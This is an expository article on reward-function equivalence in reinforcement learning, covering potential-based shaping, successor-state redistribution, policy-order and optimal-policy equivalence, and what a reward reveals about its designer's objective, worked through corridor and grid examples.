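# Reward equivalence classes and what a reward reveals about its designer's objective

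## What does it mean for two reward functions to be equivalent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent or the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes in response, and a reward function assigns a number to the change. In the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing behaviour that maximises the expected sum of those numbers. The person who writes the reward function is the designer, and the designer's objective is what he or she wants to happen in the world, whether or not the numbers express it.

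Many different reward functions produce the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and neither do some far less obvious changes. So we can't identify a single reward function by watching an agent, or infer the designer's wishes directly from the reward function. How serious this is depends on what "the same behaviour" means, which takes a few formal definitions to specify.

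### The standard model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

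An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory of states and actions. The discounted return of a trajectory is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so a reward that arrives one step later counts for a fraction γ as much. Three functions summarise how well a policy does:

- The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π.
- The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. It equals the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) over the possible next states s′.
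- The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is how much better or worse the action is than what π would get on average from that state.

J(π) is the expected return of policy π over the starting states. It ranks all policies from worst to best.

V, Q and A without a superscript stand for the best achievable versions. An action is optimal in a state if it has the highest Q there, and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. This is slightly stricter than requiring the highest J, because a policy can achieve the highest J and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

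Murphy writes the reward as R(s, a), without the next state. This form is enough in a single environment, because averaging R(s, a, s′) over the next states gives a two-argument reward that leaves every policy's value unchanged. But the average depends on the transition probabilities, so Skalse and Abate keep the third argument to compare environments.

### A corridor with three states

Take a corridor with states 1, 2 and 3. Entering state 3 ends the episode. The agent has two actions, "forward", which moves it one state along, and "stay", which leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 10 for entering state 3 and 0 otherwise.

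We can compute the values by working backwards. In state 2, going forward earns 10 at once, so V(2) = 10. Staying earns nothing and leaves the agent in state 2 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. In state 1, going forward earns nothing and leads to state 2, so V(1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

| State | V | Q of forward | Q of stay | Advantage of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
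| 1 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Going forward is optimal in both states. Each wasted step reduces the state's value by a tenth, and this is the only effect of the discount factor here.

### Same best policies, or same ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate use two definitions of equivalence, which also appear in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Two reward functions are *optimal-policy equivalent* in a given environment if they have the same optimal policies. They are *policy-order equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. An equivalence class is the set of all reward functions that are equivalent to one another under one of these definitions.

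Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way also have the same optimal policies, but the converse is false. For example, suppose an environment has one state and three actions, a, b and c, each of which leads back to that state. One reward function gives 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Another gives 2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Under both, the only optimal policy is to always take a. With γ = 0.9, the value of always taking one action is ten times its reward, so "always b" has value 10 and "always c" has value 0 under the first function, and these values are swapped under the second.

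The order in which a reward ranks suboptimal policies matters if training stops short of the optimum, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) observes. Practical algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, and a learner that ends up choosing between b and c will choose differently under the two rewards.

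Policy order is also a stricter standard than it looks, because it covers policies that randomise. Suppose a third reward function gives 10 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, so it ranks the three actions as the first one does. Under the first function, a policy that tosses a fair coin between a and c at every step has a value of 10, the same as "always b". Under the third, it has a value of 50, against 10 for "always b". The order of policies therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' rewards, as well as on how the actions rank. The two notions of equivalence coincide only when there is one state and two actions. Skalse and Abate prove that in every other environment, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies but orders the remaining policies differently.

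Both relations depend on the environment. Adding a reward of 50 for a jump straight from state 1 to state 3 would not change the ranking of policies in the corridor, because no action there makes that jump. In a building with that shortcut, the original and modified reward functions could have different optimal routes.

### Bonuses, fines and the free constant

The corridor has a more surprising equivalence in it. Replace the bonus of 10 for arriving with a fine: −1 for every step, including the last, until the agent enters state 3. One function pays for success and the other charges for time. Yet a trip that takes T steps has a return of 10γ^(T−1) under the bonus and −10(1 − γ^T) under the fine, and with γ = 0.9 a line of algebra gives

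return under the fine = 0.9 × (return under the bonus) − 10.

This holds for every trip, including one that never ends, whose return is 0 under the bonus and −10 under the fine. It also holds for the expected return of every policy, so the two rewards are policy-order equivalent. They are related by a change of scale and potential-based shaping, a general rule that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step.

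In decision theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility E[u] into aE[u] + b and leaves every preference unchanged.

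A person's preferences over gambles determine their utility function except for its scale and an additive constant. Setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1 fixes both. The utility of any outcome in between is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

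The same arithmetic applies to the corridor. Under the bonus, starting from state 1, arriving in two steps is worth 9, arriving in three is worth 8.1, and never arriving is worth 0. Arriving one step late is therefore worth the same as a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of never arriving. Under the fine, the three outcomes are worth −1.9, −2.71 and −10, and the equivalence still holds because 0.9 × (−1.9) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.71. Skalse and colleagues explicitly treat the return of a trajectory as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

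Von Neumann and Morgenstern's constant is added to the utility of a whole outcome. Adding a constant to the reward of every *step* can change which policy is best, because longer episodes collect it more times. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 2 to the reward of every step before the episode ends. From state 2, going forward now earns 12, while staying for ever earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so the best policy is to never arrive. This happens whenever the added constant exceeds 10/9. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that, where episodes can end at different times, rewards that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, likewise treats constant shifts as harmless only when something controls the length of the episode.

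### What data cannot separate

These equivalence classes also limit what a learner can infer about an unknown reward from evidence. Skalse and colleagues describe the learner's situation with a function f, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into something observable, such as an optimal policy or a ranking of trajectories. If R is the true reward, the learner's data are f(R). A sensible learner settles on some reward R′ that fits the data, which means that f(R′) = f(R). It has no way to prefer R to R′, or to any other reward with the same value of f.

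The function f thus sorts all possible reward functions into groups, with two rewards in the same group exactly when f gives the same result for both. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the *invariance partition* of f. If the true reward shares its group with others, it is only *partially identifiable*. More data does not make the group smaller, even when f(R) is a probability distribution that we know exactly from unlimited observations.

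The two notions of equivalence fit this scheme. If f returns the set of optimal policies, its groups are the optimal-policy classes. If f returns the ranking of all policies, its groups are the policy-order classes. Each policy-order class sits inside one optimal-policy class, so the ranking is more informative than the set of optimal policies.

The values V in the corridor follow from the action values Q, so any two rewards with the same Q also have the same V. No calculation from Q alone can tell them apart.

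Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the reward is used for. Any reward in the right optimal-policy class is enough to find an optimal policy for the corridor. According to Skalse and colleagues, the data are sufficient for computing g when any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. They note that the common response to partial identifiability has been to add assumptions until only one reward remains. They prefer to describe the ambiguity and ask which applications can tolerate it.

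### From behaviour to reward, and from reward to objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two motives that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for it in 2000: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for building an agent that behaves well in some domain. Any reward that produces the right driving will do for an engineer who wants to imitate an expert driver, but not for a psychologist who wants to know the driver's reasons. Skalse and Abate make this distinction too, and write mainly with the psychologist's problem in mind.

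A reward function can fit behaviour perfectly without explaining it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents that choose noisily, with better actions more likely. The logarithm of such an agent's own action probabilities is a reward that reproduces its behaviour perfectly. Under this reward, a commuter who usually takes the train would get a high reward for taking it because she usually takes it. This predicts her choices well but is useless for explaining what she wants. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns about this: "Formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence."

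Inferring a designer's objective from a reward is a separate problem from IRL. The learner already has the complete reward function, which IRL tries to infer, but not the designer's reason for choosing it. The designer of the corridor might want a parcel taken to room 3, want the corridor kept clear, or only be checking that a learning algorithm works. In each case, she could assign a reward of 10 for entering state 3. Studying the agent's behaviour would not help distinguish these objectives, since the reward already determines which policies are best.

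The two problems are easy to confuse because IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator acts on a reward that *is* the demonstrator's objective. A designer's reward is only a proxy, given to the learner in the hope that it will lead to good behaviour, and Skalse and Abate note that it can be hard to write one that reliably encourages the intended behaviour. If the designer wanted the parcel delivered unbroken but forgot to penalise dropping it, her proxy reward is not even in the same equivalence class as her objective.

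In the corridor, a bonus for arriving and a penalty for each step rank every policy identically, so someone who observes only behaviour can never tell which one the designer wrote. A learner that sees the proxy reward function can tell, and may have some grounds for thinking that a designer who penalises each step cares about time. Whether that guess is any good depends on how designers choose among equivalent rewards. Inverse reward design, which infers the objective from the proxy and the environment the designer had in mind, has to start from an assumption about how designers make that choice.

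## Why does potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Designers often add rewards to a task to make it easier to learn, a practice researchers call reward shaping. An agent that starts out acting at random in the corridor gets no reward until it happens to reach state 3. With a thousand states instead of three, that might take a very long time, so a designer might add a small reward for each step in the right direction. But the agent may then learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task.

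In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of the circle.

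*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a chain of four states that leads to a goal. Each step along the chain, forwards or backwards, has a reward of −1, entering the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose a bonus of 3 is added to every forward step along the chain. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring states gains 1 on every round trip. If it does this forever, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 from the reward for every step back fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

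We can describe the repaired bonus by giving the four states the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each step along the chain then earns its original reward plus the new state's potential minus the old state's.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of bonus is always safe, and that no other kind is safe in every environment. Fix a set of states, a set of actions and a discount factor γ. Let F(s, a, s′) be the amount that the designer adds to the reward of each step. F is *potential-based* if there is some function Φ of states, the potential, such that

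F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every step. The theorem has two halves:

- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential-based, then R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every reward function R and all transition probabilities.
- **Necessity.** If F is not potential-based, then there are some reward function R and some transition probabilities for which R and R + F have different optimal policies.

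According to the online chapter *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already proved the sufficiency half in 1975, and Ng and his co-authors added the converse.

The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to lift a weight from one point on a hill to another depends on the heights of the two points and not on the path between them. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes this analogy. In its version of path independence, which allows for discounting, two trajectories collect the same total shaping reward if they have the same start, end and length.

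### Why the added terms cancel

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds this to its discounted return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiply out the brackets, and γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So do γ²Φ(s₂), γ³Φ(s₃) and all the terms after them, up to the last state. After T steps, all that remains is

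γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as it always is when there are finitely many states, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of an infinite trajectory by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Now start in state s, take action a and follow policy π afterwards. Every trajectory that can result begins in s, so shaping changes the return of each one by −Φ(s), and it changes their average by the same amount:

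Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the prime marks values under the shaped reward. Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so the actions in s keep their ranking. The value of the state also falls by Φ(s), which leaves every advantage exactly as it was.

Klassen presents a proof that doesn't follow trajectories at all. It starts from the Bellman equation, which says that an action's optimal value is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

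Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q − Φ must be the optimal action-value function of the shaped task.

The identity for Q holds for every policy, not just the best one, so shaping subtracts the average of Φ over the starting states from every policy's expected return J. Since this amount is the same for every policy, R and R + F are policy-order equivalent, meaning they rank all policies the same way. A policy whose return is within 1 of the best possible under the shaped reward is also within 1 of the best possible under the original.

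Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that it is too strong to say an agent receives no shaping reward in a loop, since it can receive some on individual steps. With discounting, it can also receive a net shaping reward over the whole loop. If γ = 0.9, an agent that waits in a state with potential −10 receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 for every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 if it waits for ever. It would receive the same total shaping reward on any other endless trajectory from that state, so it gains nothing by waiting.

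### Two more rewards for the corridor

We can shape the corridor's reward with the potentials Φ = (9, 10, 0), the optimal values of states 1, 2 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward for going forward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 from state 1 and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 from state 2. The shaped reward for staying is −0.9 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. The table compares this reward with the one from Φ = (0, 5, 0).

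| Step | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = (9, 10, 0) | Shaped with Φ = (0, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Forward from 2 to 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay in 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Someone who saw only the numbers would probably interpret the original reward as "reach the end". With Φ = (9, 10, 0), they would naturally interpret the shaped reward as "avoid delay", because arriving gives no reward and the only non-zero rewards are penalties for standing still. With Φ = (0, 5, 0), the designer seems to want the agent to reach the midpoint, since the reward for reaching it is nearly as large as the reward for reaching the end.

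Going forward is the optimal policy under all three rewards. Under Φ = (0, 5, 0), for example, going forward is worth 9 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, while staying is worth 8.1 and 4. The gaps of 0.9 and 1 are the same as in the original task.

This makes it harder to infer the designer's objective from her reward. If the reward includes a bonus of 4.5 for reaching the midpoint, she may want the agent to pass through it for its own sake, or she may care only about the end and have added the bonus to help the agent learn faster. Potential-based shaping is a standard tool for speeding up learning, so a bonus that fits its formula is weak evidence that she values the midpoint itself.

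### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Some bonuses that don't come from a potential still leave the best policy unchanged, which is consistent with the necessity half of the theorem. One example is a penalty of 1 for staying put in the original corridor. No potential produces this penalty. For staying to carry a penalty of 1 in both states, both would need a potential of 10, and then going forward from state 1 to state 2 would also carry a penalty of 1. But going forward is still the best policy, as it was before the penalty.

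The theorem implies only that the fine does harm for *some* reward in *some* environment. In this environment, changing the reward is enough to make the fine harmful. Suppose staying in state 2 earns 1.5 per step and entering state 3 still earns 10. Waiting in state 2 forever is then worth 15, so the best policy is to wait. With the fine, waiting forever is worth only 5, so the best policy is to leave.

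We can construct such a case for any bonus F that isn't potential-based. If F depends on the action, there are two actions that lead from some state s to the same next state s′ but earn different bonuses. We can then choose an R that makes the action with the smaller bonus better by less than the difference between the bonuses, so that adding F makes the other action better.

If F depends only on the two states, the construction takes a little more work:

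1. Pick any state as a resting place, and suppose that the agent can go there directly from every state and stay for ever.
2. For each state s, add up the discounted bonuses for going straight to the resting place and staying there. If F were potential-based, this total would have to be −Φ(s), so define Φ(s) that way.
3. Since F isn't potential-based, there must be some step from s to s′ whose bonus differs from γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Call the difference Δ.
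4. Build an environment in which an agent in s can either go straight to the resting place or make a detour through s′. By the definition of Φ, the detour collects Δ more in bonuses than the direct route.
5. If Δ is positive, let R pay Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for anything else. The direct route is best under R, and the detour is best under R + F. If Δ is negative, let R pay half its size for the detour, and the preference reverses the other way.

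The bicycle's bonus fails for the same reason. Without discounting, differences in potential add up to zero around a closed loop. The bonus for riding towards the goal adds up to a positive number around a loop, so it can't come from a potential, and it makes riding in circles worth more than it should be.

The construction relies on choosing which steps are possible, so the 1999 proof assumes that any action could lead from any state to any other, as Jenner and colleagues point out. That assumption seems too broad, because designers usually know something about the environment. For example, a designer whose robot moves on a grid knows that it can't teleport, even if she doesn't know where the walls are.

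Jenner and colleagues prove that even when a designer can rule out many steps as impossible, potential-based shaping is still the only bonus that is safe for every reward and for all the transition probabilities she hasn't ruled out. This holds if, whenever a state has two possible successors, two different actions could lead to them, one to each. Other changes to a reward become safe only when the designer knows more than which steps are impossible, such as the exact transition probabilities.

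### Scale and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a multiplies every return and action value by a, so the ranking of actions and policies stays the same. The number has to be positive because zero would make all policies equally good and a negative number would reverse their order. A designer can combine scaling with shaping to get the reward aR + F, whose action values are aQ − Φ. Scale can still affect how some algorithms learn, including some that train language models.

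Adding a constant c to the reward of every step is a special case of shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the potential that produces it, which is the same in every state:

Φ = c/(γ − 1)

If the potential Φ is the same in every state, the shaping term is a constant, c = γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ. In a task that never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

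But adding 2 to the reward at every step did change the best policy in the corridor, even though the formula gives a potential of 2/(0.9 − 1) = −20 for this shift. The theorem doesn't apply because an episode in the corridor can end.

### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

After T steps, the total shaping reward is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task, the first term goes to zero. If the episode stops after T steps, the term remains, and its size depends on where and when the agent stops. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that practical algorithms always work with a limited number of steps, so this term can introduce bias even when the task has no end.

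We can now explain the corridor example. With Φ = −20 everywhere, an agent in state 2 that goes forward gets its original 10, plus 20 from −Φ(s₀), minus 18 from γΦ(s_T), for a total of 12. An agent that never arrives gets the 20 without losing the 18.

Setting the potential of state 3 to 0 fixes this. The potentials (−20, −20, 0) still add 2 to the reward for every step before the last, but they add 20 for the last step. From state 2, going forward is now worth 30 and staying forever is worth 20, so going forward is again the best policy.

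The penalty of 1 per step from the first look at the corridor also follows this rule. It is the original reward multiplied by 0.9 and shaped with Φ = (10, 10, 0). Each step before the last then gives a reward of −1, and the last gives 9 − 10 = −1.

A shorter argument also shows that a terminal state's potential must be 0. Learning algorithms set the value of a terminal state to 0 because nothing more can happen there. Shaping lowers every state's value by that state's potential, so a nonzero potential would make the terminal state's value nonzero.

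When a task has several endings, breaking the rule can send the agent to the wrong one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that must choose between two goals. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a start state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

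Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step. He explains in the 2017 paper that this isn't enough, because the states just before the two goals can have equally misleading potentials. Setting the final state's potential to 0 works because the last step then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up on the way. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state where the agent stops must then be treated as having potential 0, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it.

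### How much faster a shaped reward can be to learn

Ng and colleagues tested shaping on grids of n × n squares. Klassen gives the set-up: the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, which suggests a simple estimate of a state's value:

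Φ₀(s) = −(number of squares to the goal, across and down)/0.8

On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, the starting corner is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Each square of progress raises the potential by 1.25, so the shaped reward is 0.25 for a step closer and −2.25 for a step further away. Trying to move towards the goal earns about 0 on average, much like going forward in the corridor with Φ = (9, 10, 0). The experiments compared shaping with Φ₀, shaping with 0.5Φ₀, and no shaping.

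They also tried a harder task with five subgoals, in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is the estimated number of steps needed. It starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. They compared this with a more finely tuned potential and again with no shaping. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials can give "substantial reductions in learning time".

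*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the difference in speed for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The error is the target minus the current estimate.

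Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward, and the other instead starts with each estimate higher by Φ(s). He proved that if both go through the same experiences, their tables always change by the same amounts.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the tables have changed equally so far, so that they still differ by Φ(s) in every state. If r is the original reward for the next step, the error of the learner without shaping is

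r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where Q is the table of the learner *with* shaping. Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so we can take it out of the maximum. The expression becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and this is the error of the learner with shaping. The next update therefore changes both tables equally.

Suppose that in the corridor Φ = (9, 10, 0) and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0, while the unshaped learner starts with 9 for both actions in state 1 and 10 for both in state 2. If both stay in state 2 for a step, the shaped learner has a target of −1 and lowers its estimate from 0 to −0.5. The unshaped learner has a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and lowers its estimate from 10 to 9.5. Both estimates of staying fall by 0.5, so both learners now favour going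 forward.

The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions based on the differences between estimates in a state. Wiewiora points out that most common methods do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, or usually taking it but occasionally choosing at random. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the result without qualification to neural networks, or to methods that depend on the absolute size of the estimates. Potentials that change during training can still preserve the optimal policy, but Müller and Kudenko note that changing the initial estimates doesn't reproduce their effect.

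For a learner with a table, then, a potential works like a first guess at the value of each state. Enough experience will correct a bad guess, but this can take a long time. Wiewiora cites results showing that when an agent has to reach a goal and its initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the growth is only polynomial. A poor choice of potential can therefore make learning slower than with no shaping.

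Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, so every optimal action gave a reward of 0 and every other action gave less. Learners that began with all estimates at 1 or at −1 still hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. Those that began at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to settle.

If all estimates start at the same value q, then when the agent first tries an action, the estimate for that action rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)q. With q = 1, the estimate falls even for an optimal action that earns 0, so the agent goes on to try all the others. With q = −1, the estimate can rise for a mediocre action, and the agent may keep repeating it.

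Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct this mismatch without changing the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid of the same size with γ = 0.95, using a potential that rose towards the goal. In the version with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the learners found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their initial estimates. When those estimates started at 1, the right constant added 0.05 to the reward of each non-final step.

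A version with a reward of −1 for every step gave less reliable results. Even with the right constant, some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The constant made the potentials strongly negative, so agents received a large positive shaping reward on the final step of every episode, even when the 250-step limit cut the episode short. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. These agents didn't find the goal in the training time they had, though Müller and Kudenko expect that they would have with unlimited training.

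## Which other changes preserve behaviour, and how large are the classes?

Potential-based shaping is the only bonus that is safe for a designer who doesn't know how her environment works. If she knows the transition probabilities, her changes only have to be safe in that one environment, so she can make many more of them without altering behaviour. For example, the penalty of 1 for staying put in the corridor leaves the best policy unchanged.

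The penalty changes how the reward ranks the other policies. Under the original reward, an agent that never leaves state 1 and an agent that moves to state 2 and stays there for ever both earn nothing. With the penalty, the first has a return of −10 and the second −9. So the changes that preserve the whole ranking of policies differ from those that preserve only which policies are best, and we have to describe the two sets separately.

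### Moving reward between the outcomes of one action

Suppose an agent can cross a stream or turn back. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.8, and the episode ends either way. One reward function gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 0 for success and 40 for failure. The expected reward for crossing is 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the first and 0.2 × 40 = 8 under the second. Under both functions, turning back ends the episode with a reward of 5, so crossing is better by 3.

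This is an example of successor-state redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced under the name S′-redistribution. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where the average is over the next state S′. In the crossing example, any rewards x for success and y for failure will do if 0.8x + 0.2y = 8. Raising the reward for success by 1 means lowering the reward for failure by 4.

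Shaping can't turn one crossing reward into the other. Both outcomes end the episode, so both have potential 0, and any shaping term adds the same amount to each. Unlike shaping, redistribution also leaves all the action values exactly as they were. We can see this by rearranging the definition of Q:

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q^π(s, a) − γE[V^π(S′)]

The values on the right determine the expected reward on the left, and the expected rewards determine Q. So two rewards have the same Q for a policy exactly when they differ by redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues prove.

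Once the agent has decided to cross, it can't choose whether it succeeds, so its behaviour won't show which reward the designer wrote. Someone who read the two reward functions would probably guess opposite objectives, because a designer who wants the agent to get across is unlikely to give a reward of 40 for failure. This equivalence depends on the probability of success being exactly 0.8, since a different probability would change the two expected rewards by different amounts.

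The reward for a single attempt has a standard deviation of 4 under the first function and 16 under the second, so a learner that estimates the value of crossing by averaging its attempts needs about 16 times as many attempts to reach the same precision under the second. Redistribution preserves behaviour only for agents that maximise the expected return, so an agent that dislikes risk might cross under the first function and turn back under the second.

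The same reasoning applies when the reward for a step is random. Replacing a guaranteed reward of 10 with a fair coin toss between 0 and 20 doesn't change any expected return. Skalse and colleagues note that this adds more ambiguity to every data source that depends only on expected returns, if we want to know the full distribution of rewards for each step.

### Which changes preserve the whole ranking

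Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, successor-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The theorem first appeared in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and answers a question that Skalse and colleagues had left for future work.

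One direction is easy. We already know that shaping and scaling keep the order, and redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return.

The other direction says that nothing else works, and we can prove it in two steps. The first step shows that the two expected returns must be related by J₂ = aJ₁ + b, with a positive. For each possible step from s by a to s′, count how often a policy makes that step, giving later steps less weight according to the discount factor. The expected return is then the sum, over all steps, of this count times the reward. For any two policies, there is a third whose counts are a weighted average of theirs, with any weights we like. So policies behave like the gambles of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and J behaves like an expected utility. Two such functions that give the same order can differ only in scale and by an additive constant. (If all policies are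 equally good under both rewards, we can skip this step and take a = 1.)

For the second step, let D = R₂ − aR₁. Every policy has the same expected return, b, under D. Take a policy that chooses every action with some positive probability, so that it visits every state the agent can reach. If any action had a positive advantage under D, the policy could raise its return by choosing that action a little more often. This is impossible, so no advantage is positive. Since advantages in a state average to zero under the policy, they must all be zero, which means that Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action. Putting this into the definition of Q gives

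E[D(s, a, S′)] = V(s) − γE[V(S′)]

where V is the policy's value function under D. The right-hand side is the expected value of a shaping reward with potential Φ = −V. So D has the same expected values as a shaping reward and differs from it only by redistribution.

### Which changes preserve only the best policies

If we care only about the optimal policies, we can also change how bad the other actions are. Skalse and colleagues define an *optimality-preserving transformation* for this purpose. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is some function ψ of states for which

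E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality if and only if a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

We can think of ψ(s) as a new value that the designer is free to choose for each state. The left-hand side is what an action is worth if the state it leads to has its new value. The inequality requires that no action be worth more than the new value of the state where it is taken. The actions that used to be optimal must be worth exactly that value, and all others must be worth less.

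Since every state has at least one optimal action, the largest value of the left-hand side in each state is ψ(s). This is the Bellman equation for the optimal values under R₂, whose only solution is the optimal value function of R₂, so ψ is that function. The actions that achieve equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and by definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the condition holds when we take ψ to be the optimal value function of R₂. This proves the second theorem in Skalse and Abate, that two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation.

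The "only if" in the condition for equality is necessary. Without it, a reward of 0 everywhere would count as a transformation of any reward, with ψ = 0, because every action is optimal under the zero reward.

The definition also gives us a recipe for writing new rewards. Call the amount by which an action's value falls below the best in its state its *shortfall*, which is the optimal advantage with the sign reversed. Choose any ψ, give the optimal actions a shortfall of 0, and give each of the others any positive shortfall. The expected rewards are then

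E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(S′)] − shortfall of a in s.

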